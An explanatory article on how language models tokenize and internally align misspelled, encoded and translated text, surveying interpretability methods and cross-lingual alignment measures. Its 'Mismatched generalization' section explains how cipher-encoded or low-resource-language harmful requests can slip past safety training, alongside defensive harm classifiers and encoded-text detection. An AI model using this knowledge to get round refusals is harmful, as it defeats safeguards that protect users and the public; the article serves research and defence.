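# How language models decode misspelled, encoded and foreign-language text into shared meaning, layer by layer

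## How a language model turns text into layers of vectors

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all such models are transformers, which represent the text as numbers and revise those numbers in a series of similar steps called layers. Users write to these models in English, in Hindi and in Hindi typed with Latin letters. They make typos, and they occasionally use a cipher or Base64, a scheme that rewrites any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A text's surface form is its language, script, spelling or encoding, as opposed to its meaning.

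Models often give much the same answer to a question whether it is misspelled, encoded or written in another language. Texts that look nothing alike at the input must therefore begin to have the same effect somewhere inside the model. Researchers study how many layers from the input it takes for the internal representations of texts with the same meaning to become similar. This growing similarity is called convergence. They also study how much information about the original language, script or encoding remains in the model afterwards.

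The word "flower" makes a convenient test case. The last column of the table counts bytes, the units in which computers store text.

| Surface form | What it is | Characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| flower | English | 6 | 6 |
| flwoer | typing error | 6 | 6 |
| fl0w3r | leetspeak, with digits for letters | 6 | 6 |
| fleur | French | 5 | 5 |
| फूल | Hindi in its native script, Devanagari | 3 | 9 |
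| phool | Hindi in Latin letters | 5 | 5 |
| sybjre | ROT13, every letter moved 13 places in the alphabet | 6 | 6 |
| Zmxvd2Vy | Base64 | 8 | 8 |

### From letters to tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The network receives only these numbers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single symbols, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a large sample of text, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Frequent strings end up as one token and rare strings as several. Even a misspelling can become a single token if the sample contains enough of it. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş,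 Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives "teh" in web text as a likely case.

In the vocabulary of Llama-2, an open model family from Meta, "flower" is a single token, and so is the Chinese 花. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, searched that vocabulary for Chinese words with this property and translated the list into other languages, dropping words that began with the same token as the English. Among the remaining words, 31 of 56 were single tokens in French, 45 of 104 in German, 15 of 115 in Russian and 1 of 99 in Estonian.

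A single typo can split a word into several tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps "doctor" whole but splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", while Llama-3.2's splits "doctro" into "do", "ct" and "ro". *From Tokens to Words* (2024) shows the same effect for "development", which is one token when spelled correctly. Swapping two letters gives "de", "vel", "p" and "oment", and adding an f gives "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment", where "elf" is an unrelated English word. Misspellings such as "flwoer" and "fl0w3r" are probably split too.

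Ciphers do this to every word. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, took a 613-character English passage that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits into 128 tokens and shifted every letter three places along the alphabet. The shifted text took 294 tokens, or about two characters per token, compared with nearly five in the original. (ROT13 is the same cipher with a shift of 13 places.) The effect is regular enough to be used to detect encoded text. A cutoff of 2.92 characters per token separated about 20,000 ordinary English prompts from their shifted, reversed, leetspeak, binary and Base64 versions with 99.8% accuracy. Base64 encodes three bytes at a time, so a word's encoding also depends on its position in the text. With one space in front, "flower" becomes "IGZsb3dlcg==", which has little in common with the string in the table.

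The number of tokens needed for Hindi text depends on the tokenizer. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compares token counts for 2,009 sentences available in both English and Hindi. GPT-4's tokenizer uses 4.78 times as many tokens for the Hindi, about one per character. The ratio is 4.43 for Qwen2.5, 2.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.57 for GPT-4o. On a separate set of 10,000 Hindi strings, writing the text in Latin letters reduced GPT-4's token count by 60% but raised GPT-4o's by 8%.

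Altıntaş's group tested how much the splitting of text into tokens matters by training fourteen models of about a billion parameters each, identical except for their tokenizers, and giving them easy questions in clean and altered versions. The models lost an average of 24% of their accuracy on the altered questions, ranging from 17% with the most robust tokenizer to 27% with the least. Much larger models, trained for far longer, did only modestly better. The model with ByT5's tokenizer, which treats every byte as a token, lost 22%. Its token counts for the eight forms of "flower" would be the byte counts in the table, and it has no whole-word tokens for an alteration to break up. Since it does barely better than average, fragmentation cannot be the whole difficulty.

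Decorative Unicode letters did the most damage, with an average loss of 53%. The model with the XGLM tokenizer lost only 11%, because this tokenizer converts styled letters to plain ones before splitting the text into tokens. The styled and plain versions are therefore identical before the first layer, and the network doesn't need to make their vectors converge.

### From tokens to hidden states

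The model uses each token number to look up a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, in an embedding table with one fixed vector per vocabulary entry. In Llama-2, the vectors have 4,096 to 8,192 numbers and pass through 32 to 80 layers, depending on the size of the model. The starting vector for "ro" is the same at the end of "doctro" as anywhere else, and nothing yet links the pieces of "sybjre" to "flower".

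Every layer then adds something to the vectors:

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + f(h^{(l)})$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is a hidden state, the vector at one token position after layer $l$, and $f$ is the update that the next layer computes. The running sum of these updates is the residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as one stream per token position that every layer reads from and writes to.

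The update has two parts. Attention moves information between positions by adding to each one a weighted mixture from the current and earlier tokens. The feed-forward block, a small network also known as a multilayer perceptron, then transforms each position on its own. Attention cannot use later tokens, so at "doct" the model has no access to the "ro" that follows, and a representation of the whole misspelled word can form only at "ro" or later. Early layers do much of this joining of fragments, which is called detokenization.

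Because each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, traces of the input's surface form remain unless a later layer cancels them by adding their opposite. A model might carry both the meaning "flower" and the fact that the input was in Base64 through all its layers.

After the last layer $L$, the model rescales the hidden state (normalization) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

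$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U \,\text{norm}(h^{(L)}))$$

The model does this at every position, and the probabilities at the last position determine the next token. Answers in different languages, such as Hindi and French, require different tokens, so hidden states that have converged must separate again before the output.

### Reading and changing hidden states

Hidden states are only numbers, and researchers have four main ways to find out what they hold.

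The logit lens applies the unembedding step too early, to the hidden state of a middle layer:

$$p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}(W_U \,\text{norm}(h^{(l)}))$$

The result is a ranking of words at each layer, as if that layer were the last. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. In an example from Wendler and colleagues, Llama-2 translates "fleur" into Chinese. The last layer correctly ranks 花 first, but the layers before it rank the English word "flower" first. This is one case of a wider pattern in multilingual models.

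*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) notes that the model's real output depends on $h^{(l)}$ plus the sum of all later updates, which the lens omits. The top-ranked word at layer 10 may therefore rank much lower by layer 20. The lens also misses any part of the hidden state that does not point toward an output word, and Wendler and colleagues found that this part is the larger share for most of Llama-2's depth. So an early layer that looks unreadable through the lens may still hold a lot of information that does not correspond to output words.

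A refinement, the tuned lens, trains a small correction for each layer that brings its reading closer to the final output. This gives better-calibrated predictions. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites experiments in which such readings contained facts that a model had been told to keep secret. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because a correction trained to reproduce the final Chinese word would hide the English they were looking for.

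A linear probe asks a narrower question. The researcher picks a property, such as "this text is in Hindi", collects hidden states from texts with and without it, and fits a simple classifier. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which used probes to detect hazards, fitted one at every layer in the standard form

$$P(\text{hazard} \mid h^{(l)}) = \sigma(w_l \cdot h^{(l)} + b_l)$$

where $w_l$ and $b_l$ are learned and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. An accurate probe establishes that the property, or something that goes along with it in the data, can be recovered from that layer. If all the harmful examples happen to be longer than the harmless ones, a probe for harm may be a probe for length. The check is to test it on texts that break the coincidence.

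Similarity measures compare two hidden states directly, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. A raw cosine means little, since hidden states from one layer can resemble each other whatever the texts are about. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, therefore subtract a baseline. For $N$ English sentences $e_i$ and their translations $t_i$, their score is

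$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos(e_i, t_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \cos(e_i, t_j)$$

The score is the average similarity of true translation pairs minus the average similarity of mismatched ones. Each sentence is represented by the average of its token vectors, because texts such as "flower" and its Base64 form have different numbers of tokens and can't be matched token by token. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, identify unequal token counts as a general limit on comparing languages inside a model. A high score shows that the representations are alike, but the similarity may come from shared meaning or from something else, such as topic or length.

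Lenses, probes and similarity scores only observe. Interventions change a hidden state and let the rest of the model run on from there. In activation patching the new state comes from another run. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, describe a case with two prompts, one placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris and one placing the Colosseum in Rome. If a hidden state copied from the first run into the second makes the model answer "Paris", that state was sufficient to produce the answer in that context. Steering adds a chosen vector instead, $h \leftarrow h + \gamma v$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength and $v$ is often a difference between two states, such as the one for "love" minus the one for "hate". The opposite operation removes a direction. With $\hat{d}$ a vector of length one,

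$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

deletes whatever the hidden state holds along $\hat{d}$ and leaves the rest alone. If a behaviour disappears as a result, the model was relying on that direction.

These experiments can also mislead. Schut and colleagues warn that steering may push hidden states outside the range the model normally produces, so they checked its output for stuttering and incoherence. A failed patch is even harder to interpret. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model from Google, prompts that name a country and ask for its capital. Copying the state for Japan over the one for Russia changed the answer to "Tokyo" up to layer 21. From layer 22 on, the answer stayed "Moscow" because the model had already copied information about the country to later positions. Someone who tried the patch only at layer 22 could wrongly conclude that the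 state did not matter.

Zahedi and colleagues also give the clearest demonstration that a model does not always use the information that can be read from its hidden states. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model must work out "Texas" before it can answer "Austin". On questions of this type, a lens can find the intermediate place both at the city's name and at the position where the answer appears. Swapping it for another place at the city's name redirected the answer in 92 to 98% of cases, but the model did not use it at the answer position. A model can also use information that a lens cannot find. In tasks on antonyms and English–French translation, the lens they used for swapping words could not find the word at its own position in the early layers, yet copying that hidden state from another prompt changed the answer 80 to 88% of the time. *Interpretability without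 actionability* reports a more serious practical failure, in which mechanistic methods could not correct a model's errors even though its internal representations were near-perfect. When a lens finds an English word in a middle layer, or a probe detects harm there, an intervention is therefore still needed to test whether the model uses that information.

### Mismatched generalization

Safety researchers care about convergence because of a gap between two kinds of training. A model first learns from a huge and varied body of text, including many languages and a fair amount of encoded material. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, using far fewer examples. The model's general abilities can then extend to kinds of text that its safety training does not cover, which *Jailbroken* (Wei and colleagues, 2023) calls mismatched generalization. Verma and colleagues suggest that the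 likely cause is that the safety data is less varied than the original training text. They include ciphers and low-resource languages, which have little training text, among the affected forms.

An encoded harmful request is risky when a model can decode it well enough to answer but does not refuse. These failures look the same from the outside, but they have at least two possible causes. The model's hidden states may not represent the request as harmful, so the model needs better recognition of harm. Or they may represent it as harmful without triggering a refusal, and a developer could then use the information already there. Verma and colleagues try to do this by choosing the layer where translations are most alike and training a small harm classifier on its hidden states, using only half of their 73 natural and cipher languages. Whether the classifier works on the other half depends on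 how far those languages have converged by that layer.

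## Measuring how closely translated sentences align at each layer

Researchers find the layer where translations are most alike by computing a similarity score at every layer. Plotting the scores against depth gives an alignment curve, which is low where hidden states depend mostly on the language of the text and high where translations have similar hidden states. Most studies use much the same method, but small differences in it can change both the height of the curve and the position of its peak.

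### Building the curve

To measure alignment at each layer, researchers start with parallel sentences, which are translations of one another. Many take them from FLORES-200, a set of English sentences from Wikimedia with human-checked translations into 204 combinations of language and script. Researchers then run the model on each sentence separately, usually without an instruction, and save the hidden states after every layer.

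The next step is to pool each sentence's hidden states into a single vector. Verma and colleagues use the plain mean. Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, point out a drawback. Attention reaches only earlier tokens, so the states at the start of a sentence contain nothing about the rest of it, yet a plain mean gives them full weight. Their alternative is a mean in which later tokens count for more:

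$$e = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t h_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{t}{1+2+\dots+T}$$

In a four-token sentence, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Another common choice is to keep only the last token's state, which can include information from the whole sentence. But the model also uses that state to predict the next word, so it can hold less information about the sentence's meaning.

At each layer, the researcher then compares the pooled vectors of the two languages. Researchers disagree mostly about how to compare them.

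### Why unrelated sentences look alike

A small test in David Noel Ng's *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026) shows that the raw cosine between a sentence and its translation reveals little. Ng gave Qwen3.5-27B, a 64-layer model from Alibaba, four inputs: a sentence about photosynthesis and a line of poetry about the moon, each in English and in Chinese. At the embedding layer, the cosines between them were 0.4 to 0.6. By about layer 5, the cosines for all six pairs were close to 1, even for the English sentence about photosynthesis and the Chinese line about the moon. The averages were 0.920 for translations, 0.882 for different content in the same language, and 0.835 for pairs that differed in both content and language.

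Unrelated sentences score this high because all hidden states at a given layer have a large component in common. Suppose that each one is the sum of a shared vector of length $M$ and an individual deviation of length $D$, perpendicular to the shared vector. If $c_{ij}$ is the cosine between the deviations of sentences $i$ and $j$, the raw cosine between their hidden states is

$$\cos(h_i, h_j) = \frac{M^2 + D^2 c_{ij}}{M^2 + D^2}$$

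When the shared vector is three times as long as the deviations, two sentences with nothing in common ($c_{ij} = 0$) have a cosine of 0.9. The cosine ranges only from 0.8, when the deviations are opposite, to 1, when they are identical.

One remedy is centring, which means subtracting the mean hidden state of all the test sentences at a layer from each sentence's state before computing cosines. In Ng's test, translation pairs then stand out clearly from about layer 10 to layer 50, while pairs in the same language with different content show the opposite pattern. Ng concludes that the model is actively separating content from language.

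Centring itself produces some of that contrast. Centred vectors add up to zero, so if $n$ of them have equal length, their pairwise cosines must average $-1/(n-1)$, which is $-1/3$ for four inputs. If the translation pairs have high cosines, the other pairs must have negative cosines, regardless of the model. With hundreds of sentences this effect nearly vanishes, but the result still depends on which sentences go into the mean. For instance, using a separate mean for each language would also remove any constant offset between the languages.

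### The U-Score

The other remedy is to leave the vectors alone and subtract the average for mismatched pairs, as in the score from Verma's group given earlier. They call it the Universality Score, or U-Score. Take two English sentences and their Hindi translations, with these cosines at some layer:

| | Hindi sentence 1 | Hindi sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **English sentence 1** | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| **English sentence 2** | 0.86 | 0.90 |

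The true pairs average 0.91 and the mismatched pairs 0.87, so the U-Score is 0.04. The raw figure of 0.91 would overstate how closely the translations align, because sentences with different meanings score almost as high.

To measure how misleading raw cosines are, Kargaran and colleagues computed two averages for each of 116 languages: the cosine between English sentences and their translations, and the cosine between English sentences and unrelated ones. Across languages, the two averages had a correlation of 0.92 in Gemma 1 7B and 0.91 in Llama 1 7B, so languages that scored high for translations mostly scored high for unrelated sentences too.

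The U-Score has its own weakness, because its size depends on the shared component. In the formula above, a gap of 0.4 between the deviations of matched and mismatched pairs gives a U-Score of 0.04 if $M$ is three times $D$, but 0.2 if the two are equal. The score can therefore rise fivefold from one layer to the next even if the meanings align no better. A peak may mark the layer with the best alignment or one where the shared component is small.

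In Llama-3.3-70B, the average U-Score for 53 natural languages is highest in the middle of the network, peaking at layer 57 of 81, about 70% of the way through. Scores for ciphers stay far lower. A harm classifier was also more accurate at layer 57 than at layer 10, layer 75 or the last layer, which gives some independent support for choosing layer 57. But these layers are widely spaced, and layers 50 or 60 might have done as well.

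### Retrieval accuracy

Translation retrieval avoids the problem of scale because it depends only on which cosine is largest. For each English sentence, the researcher finds the most similar sentence in the other language and checks whether it is the correct translation. The fraction of correct matches is called precision at 1, or P@1.

MEXA, the measure that gives Kargaran's paper its name, applies the test in both directions at once. With $c_{ij}$ now the cosine between sentence $i$ in one language and sentence $j$ in the other, the score for $n$ sentence pairs is

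$$\text{MEXA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left(c_{ii} > \max_{j \neq i}\{c_{ij}, c_{ji}\}\right)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the true pair has a higher cosine than every mismatched pair in its row and column, and 0 otherwise. In the example above, both true pairs meet this condition, so MEXA is 1. If the mismatched cosines were 0.91 and 0.83 instead of 0.88 and 0.86, their average would not change and the U-Score would still be 0.04. But the second true pair's cosine, 0.90, would be lower than 0.91, so MEXA would fall to 0.5.

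With 100 sentences, a high score is very unlikely to arise by chance. In a random table for $n$ sentences, each true pair has a probability of $1/(2n-1)$ of being the highest value in its row and column, so for 100 sentences the probability of a score of 0.05 or more is 0.00016. Kargaran's group therefore used only the first 100 FLORES sentences for each language, so the method took little enough computation to run on hundreds of languages.

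A true pair that beats the mismatched pairs by 0.001 counts as much as one that beats them by 0.3, so the score can't measure further convergence once a language reaches 1. Kargaran's group expect all well-resourced languages to score high, so they avoided benchmarks that cover only about ten of them. The score also depends on the set of sentences. If each one has a different topic, a vector that encodes only the topic is enough to pick the right translation. Adding more sentences, or more similar ones, makes the test harder and lowers the score.

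The main evidence for MEXA is that its scores predict how well models perform in other languages. For nine models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, the scores' correlation with accuracy across languages averaged 0.90. On Belebele, a reading test, the correlation was 0.93 for Gemma 1 and 0.84 for Llama 1, compared with 0.77 and 0.65 using raw cosines. These correlations don't show that alignment causes the accuracy, since a language with plenty of training text would probably score well on both. How much alignment with English helps also depends on how good the model's English is. Llama 2 is better aligned than OLMo 1.7, but its English is weaker, and the two perform about equally in other languages.

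As expected, alignment with English in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B starts low and rises toward the middle layers, more steeply for high-resource languages. In two-dimensional plots, the sentence vectors clustered by language at layers 0 and 32 but mixed at layer 13. Some very low-resource languages, which had the lowest alignment scores, still formed their own clusters at layer 13.

Comparisons between models can depend on whether one averages alignment scores over all layers or uses each language's best layer. Across 116 languages, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.40 over all layers and the 70B version averaged 0.41. At each language's best layer, the average was 0.65 for the 8B model and 0.77 for the 70B model.

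### CKA and SoftCKA

Representational similarity indices compare the two languages less directly, by measuring how the sentences within each language relate to one another and then how closely the two patterns match.

The older indices use canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from the 1930s. It finds weighted sums of the coordinates in one set of vectors that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums in the other. In 2017 and 2018, researchers adapted it to neural networks as SVCCA and PWCCA. CCA can stretch and mix coordinates freely, so if the vectors have more dimensions than there are sentences, it finds perfect correlations even in noise. A language model's vectors have thousands of dimensions, and many test sets have only a few hundred sentences.

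Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, has largely replaced these indices. In its linear form, the researcher centres the English vectors and makes a table $A$ of the dot products between every two of them, then makes a table $B$ in the same way for the other language. The score measures how well the tables agree:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}^2 \; \sum_{ij} B_{ij}^2}}$$

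The score rises if the photosynthesis sentence is close to the vaccination sentence and far from the contracts sentence in both languages. The calculation never compares an English vector directly with a Hindi one. Rotating all the Hindi vectors, or shifting them all by the same amount, doesn't change the score.

*Similarity of neural networks representations* (2026) recommends linear CKA over cosines for comparing layers. It argues that cosines are affected by the mean when the vectors are not centred, depend on the order of the coordinates and cannot handle layers of different widths. The last two objections do not apply to two languages at the same layer of the same model, because the coordinates are already the same. In that case, CKA's invariance to rotation can even be a disadvantage. English and Hindi can get a perfect score if their vectors have the same internal arrangement but lie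 in entirely different regions of the space, and a classifier trained on the English vectors might then fail on the Hindi ones.

Small samples also inflate CKA. With two sentences, the score is always exactly 1. With a hundred unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions, nearly all pairs are close to perpendicular, so both tables of pairwise similarities resemble the identity matrix and the score is high. Shuffling the translations should bring the score close to zero, so a score that stays high after shuffling is a sign of this inflation.

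Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, developed a variant called SoftCKA that needs no pooling. For a sentence and its translation, it compares every token $i$ of one with every token $j$ of the other:

$$K_{12}[i,j] = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - y_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

An entry is 1 for identical hidden states and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\sigma$. Two more tables, $K_{11}$ and $K_{22}$, compare each sentence's tokens with one another. After removing the row and column averages from each table, the researcher squares the entries and adds them up, which gives $h_{12}$, $h_{11}$ and $h_{22}$. The score sums these over all sentence pairs $s$:

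$$\text{SoftCKA} = \frac{\sum_s h_{12}^{(s)}}{\sqrt{\sum_s h_{11}^{(s)} \; \sum_s h_{22}^{(s)}}}$$

Unlike CKA, this measure compares vectors across languages directly, so a large distance between English and Hindi lowers the score. Long sentences dominate the score because a pair with twice as many tokens has four times as many table entries. The formula also includes no mismatched sentences for comparison, so commas and other tokens that resemble each other in any two texts could raise the score without any shared meaning.

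Bandarkar's group found SoftCKA less noisy than the alternatives they tried. In ordinary models, its score rises smoothly toward the middle layers and falls in the last ones, in line with the other measures. The group counts this in its favour but notes that a smooth curve does not prove the score is faithful.

### Information imbalance

The measures so far treat the two languages symmetrically. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to identify the most semantically informative deep representations*, use one that can differ by direction. For each English sentence, they find its nearest neighbour among the other English sentences. They then look up how close the translations of those two sentences are in Spanish, as a rank among all the neighbours, with 0 for the nearest. For $N$ sentences the information imbalance is

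$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N-1}\,\langle r^B \mid r^A = 0 \rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote the average Spanish rank of the English nearest neighbours. The value is 0 if English neighbourhoods predict Spanish ones perfectly and about 1 if they predict nothing, so low values mean strong alignment. At 0.2, the average English neighbour is a tenth of the way down the Spanish list.

Acevedo's group took sentence pairs of 40 to 80 tokens from translated books. They joined the last 20 token states of each sentence into one vector and kept only the sign of each number to save memory. They left out the final two tokens, which were consistently punctuation and made any two sentences look similar. When they shuffled the translations as a control, the imbalance went to 1 at every layer.

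For English to Spanish, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, has a broad minimum of about 0.2 between 40% and 90% of its depth. Llama-3.1-8B reaches only about 0.3, in a narrower region around 30% depth. Although Spanish and Italian are closely related, they align less closely with each other than with English in DeepSeek-V3, and German–Hungarian never gets below 0.5. Acevedo's group suspects that the amount of training text matters more than how closely the languages are related. The comparison is imperfect because different language pairs may come from different novels.

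### Shared content against shared language

Testing whether meaning matters more than language at a given layer requires comparing the similarity of translations with the similarity of same-language sentences on different topics. Ng's *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* (2026) makes this comparison using one sentence on each of eight topics in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Russian and Hindi. The 64 sentences form 2,016 pairs, of which 224 share only their content, 224 share only their language, and 1,568 share neither.

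In the first few layers of Qwen3.5-27B, same-language pairs are more alike than same-content pairs. From about layer 10 to layer 45, same-content pairs are more alike, so a Hindi sentence on photosynthesis is closer to its Japanese translation than to a Hindi sentence on cooking. In the last layers, same-language pairs are again more alike. Ng found the same three phases in MiniMax M2.5, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B, each from a different developer than Qwen.

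The average cosine similarities for Qwen3.5-27B are 0.902 for pairs with the same content, 0.891 for pairs in the same language and 0.829 for pairs that share neither. These are almost certainly raw cosines, although Ng describes them as centred. Cosines between centred vectors of similar length would average about −0.02 over all the pairs, but these average 0.84. Compared with unrelated pairs, shared content raises the similarity by 0.073 and shared language raises it by 0.062. The averages appear to cover all layers, including the early and late ones where language dominates, so they are consistent with the curves. However, these averages alone are weak evidence for Ng's description of language identity as having "almost vanished" in the middle layers.

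Convergence is weaker between notations that differ more. Ng also wrote each of 12 formulas, such as the one for kinetic energy, as an English sentence, a Python function with single-letter variables, and LaTeX, a typesetting code for mathematics. In the first ten layers, centred cosines rose above 0.6 for different formulas in the same notation and were below −0.2 for the same formula in different notations. The two values became equal around layer 25, and the same formula in different notations scored only slightly higher between about layers 27 and 33.

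### Where alignment peaks

In these results, alignment is low in the first layers, higher in the middle and usually lower again at the end, but the exact layers differ.

| Measure | Model | Texts | Strongest alignment (share of depth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Score | Llama-3.3-70B | English and 53 languages | 0.70 |
| Information imbalance | DeepSeek-V3 | English to Spanish | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Information imbalance | Llama-3.1-8B | English to Spanish | about 0.3 |
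| Same-content against same-language cosines | Qwen3.5-27B | eight languages | 0.16 to 0.70 |

Alignment peaked later in the larger of the two Llama models, but the two studies also used different languages, texts, pooling methods and measures, any of which could have moved the peak.

Pooling tokens by averaging flattens the curve and makes the ends of the network look less language-specific than they are. When Acevedo's group averaged all the tokens instead of joining the last 20, translations looked more alike at every layer, especially the first and last. For MEXA, the effect of pooling depends on the text. On FLORES, last-token vectors and position-weighted means predicted benchmark accuracy equally well, with correlations of 0.93. On Bible verses, the correlation was 0.88 for the weighted mean but only 0.77 for the last token. In a large training set, Kargaran's group found exact Bible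 sentences in 92 times as many documents as exact FLORES sentences. They suspect that the last state of a memorized verse mostly encodes the verse's next word.

Sentence length strongly affects the height of the peak. With sentences of 100 to 200 tokens and about 50 token states per sentence, DeepSeek-V3's minimum imbalance falls from 0.2 to about 0.05. Longer sentences contain more information that a translation can share, so they are easier to match. In SoftCKA, long sentences also shift the whole curve, including its peak, toward the layers where they align best. Acevedo and colleagues found that English–Italian pairs also looked more alike when DeepSeek had produced the translation than when a human had.

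The choice of measure affects the position of the peak more directly. Retrieval accuracy can stay at its maximum for many layers, so no single layer is best. The U-Score still changes across those layers because it depends on the size of the margin and on the shared component. Reporting a range of layers is therefore safer than reporting a single one, especially when a second measure supports that range. Acevedo's group checked their results with a score based on how many nearest neighbours two languages share, and the results were compatible.

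### Jumps in hybrid-attention models

Alignment does not rise and fall smoothly across the layers of every model. Full attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, so many recent models use it in only some layers. Their other layers are recurrent, carrying forward a compressed summary of the text instead of attending to every earlier token. Bandarkar and colleagues measured SoftCKA between English and 13 other languages to compare four of these hybrid models with similar non-hybrid ones.

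The hybrids' alignment curves are jagged, rising ahead of each full-attention layer and changing most sharply at the first one. Models that mix full attention with sliding-window attention, which covers only recent tokens, show no such jumps. In the hybrid version of IBM's Granite 4.0, all 13 languages are less aligned with English than in the ordinary version. The same is true of 11 languages in Ring-mini-linear-2.0 and 10 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, while results for the OLMo pair are mixed. Most of these pairs also differ in their training, so the lower alignment may not come from the recurrent layers.

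A second measure supports the special role of the first full-attention layer. Two of the hybrids send each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks, and Bandarkar's group checked whether translations went to the same ones. In both hybrids, this agreement stayed roughly flat until the first full-attention layer and then rose, while in their non-hybrid counterparts it rose from the start. The layer's effect is less clear. In three hybrids, the update it adds to the residual stream is unusually similar across languages, but in Ring-mini-linear-2.0 and the related Ling-2.6-flash it is unusually different.

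Bandarkar's group then tested the order of the layers by training small hybrid models to imitate Qwen3-4B on text in 27 languages. All the models used full attention in a quarter of their layers and differed only in where those layers were placed. The four layouts that began with full attention needed at most about 40% of the training text to match the final loss of the conventional layout, which begins with recurrent layers. Moving each full-attention layer from the end of its block to the beginning produced the largest gains in Telugu, Malayalam, Tamil, Burmese and Khmer. Tokenizers often split these languages' non-Latin scripts into many pieces, and the group suggests that the first layer matters because of detokenization.

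## How early layers rebuild split, misspelled and scrambled words

A model has to join a word's fragments before it can treat a split word like its translation, or a typo like the correct spelling. The fragments often mean nothing on their own. For example, Llama-2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

In the usual account, detokenization happens in three overlapping steps, all at the word's last fragment. Attention first brings in information from the earlier fragments. Feed-forward blocks then add a vector that represents the whole word, while information about the separate fragments fades. Researchers mostly agree on the first step but disagree about how the second works.

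### Gathering the fragments

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues measured the attention weight from the second token of a word to the first, using 5,571 two-token words in Llama-2-7B. The weight was high in the first two or three layers, then fell by up to 90%. For comparison, the weight from single-token words to the preceding token had a much lower early peak but was higher than that of the split words in later layers. The model thus draws heavily on a word's earlier tokens in its first few layers and hardly at all afterwards.

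Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, investigated how attention finds the right fragments. They studied GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using only its weights and without running it on any text. Each layer of GPT-2 has 12 attention heads, which compute attention in parallel. In the first layer, the score that head $h$ gives to an earlier token $j$ from the current token $i$ is a sum of six terms. One of them compares the two tokens' embeddings:

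$$\frac{e_i \, W_h \, e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the embeddings, $W_h$ combines the head's learned weights, and the $\sigma$ values come from normalization. Kamoda's group computed this term with every token in the vocabulary as the earlier token. When the current token is "iens", head 7 gives its two highest scores to "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the highest scores go to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

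The group then tested whether token pairs that often occur together in web text tend to get high scores. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a random positive pair scores higher than a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. Head 7 had an average AUC of 0.88. Head 1, which mostly links a token to earlier copies of itself, had 0.40. Two of the other terms depend on position and favour nearby tokens, so together the terms direct attention to fragments that are related and close. The weights do not show how the model turns this mechanism off when the current token is already a complete word.

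### Forming a vector for the whole word

Kaplan's group first checked whether hidden states distinguish real words from nonwords. They made the nonwords by shuffling tokens among 10,000 multi-token words, keeping first tokens at the start and last tokens at the end. They then used a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups based on the last token's hidden state in Llama-2-7B. Its accuracy was near chance in the first layers, rose quickly between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13. With the second-to-last token's hidden state, accuracy reached only 61%. The difference therefore appears when the word is complete, and familiar token sequences cannot explain most of it.

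They next tried to read out which word the model had formed. They took words that the tokenizer keeps whole and split them artificially, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked whether the vector in the embedding table closest to the last fragment's hidden state was the one for the whole word, "cats". This is a logit lens that uses input embeddings in place of the unembedding matrix. They repeated the test after adding a typo to each word by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter.

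Words that always take several tokens have no single vector in the table. For these words, the group copied the last token's hidden state into a new prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and checked whether the model produced the original word.

| Words | Correct at the best layers | Correct at one or more layers |
|---|---|---|
| Artificially split | over 80%, around layer 15 | 93.2% |
| With a typo | about 40%, around layer 15 | 66% |
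| Always several tokens | 64%, layers 5 to 7 | 77.4% |

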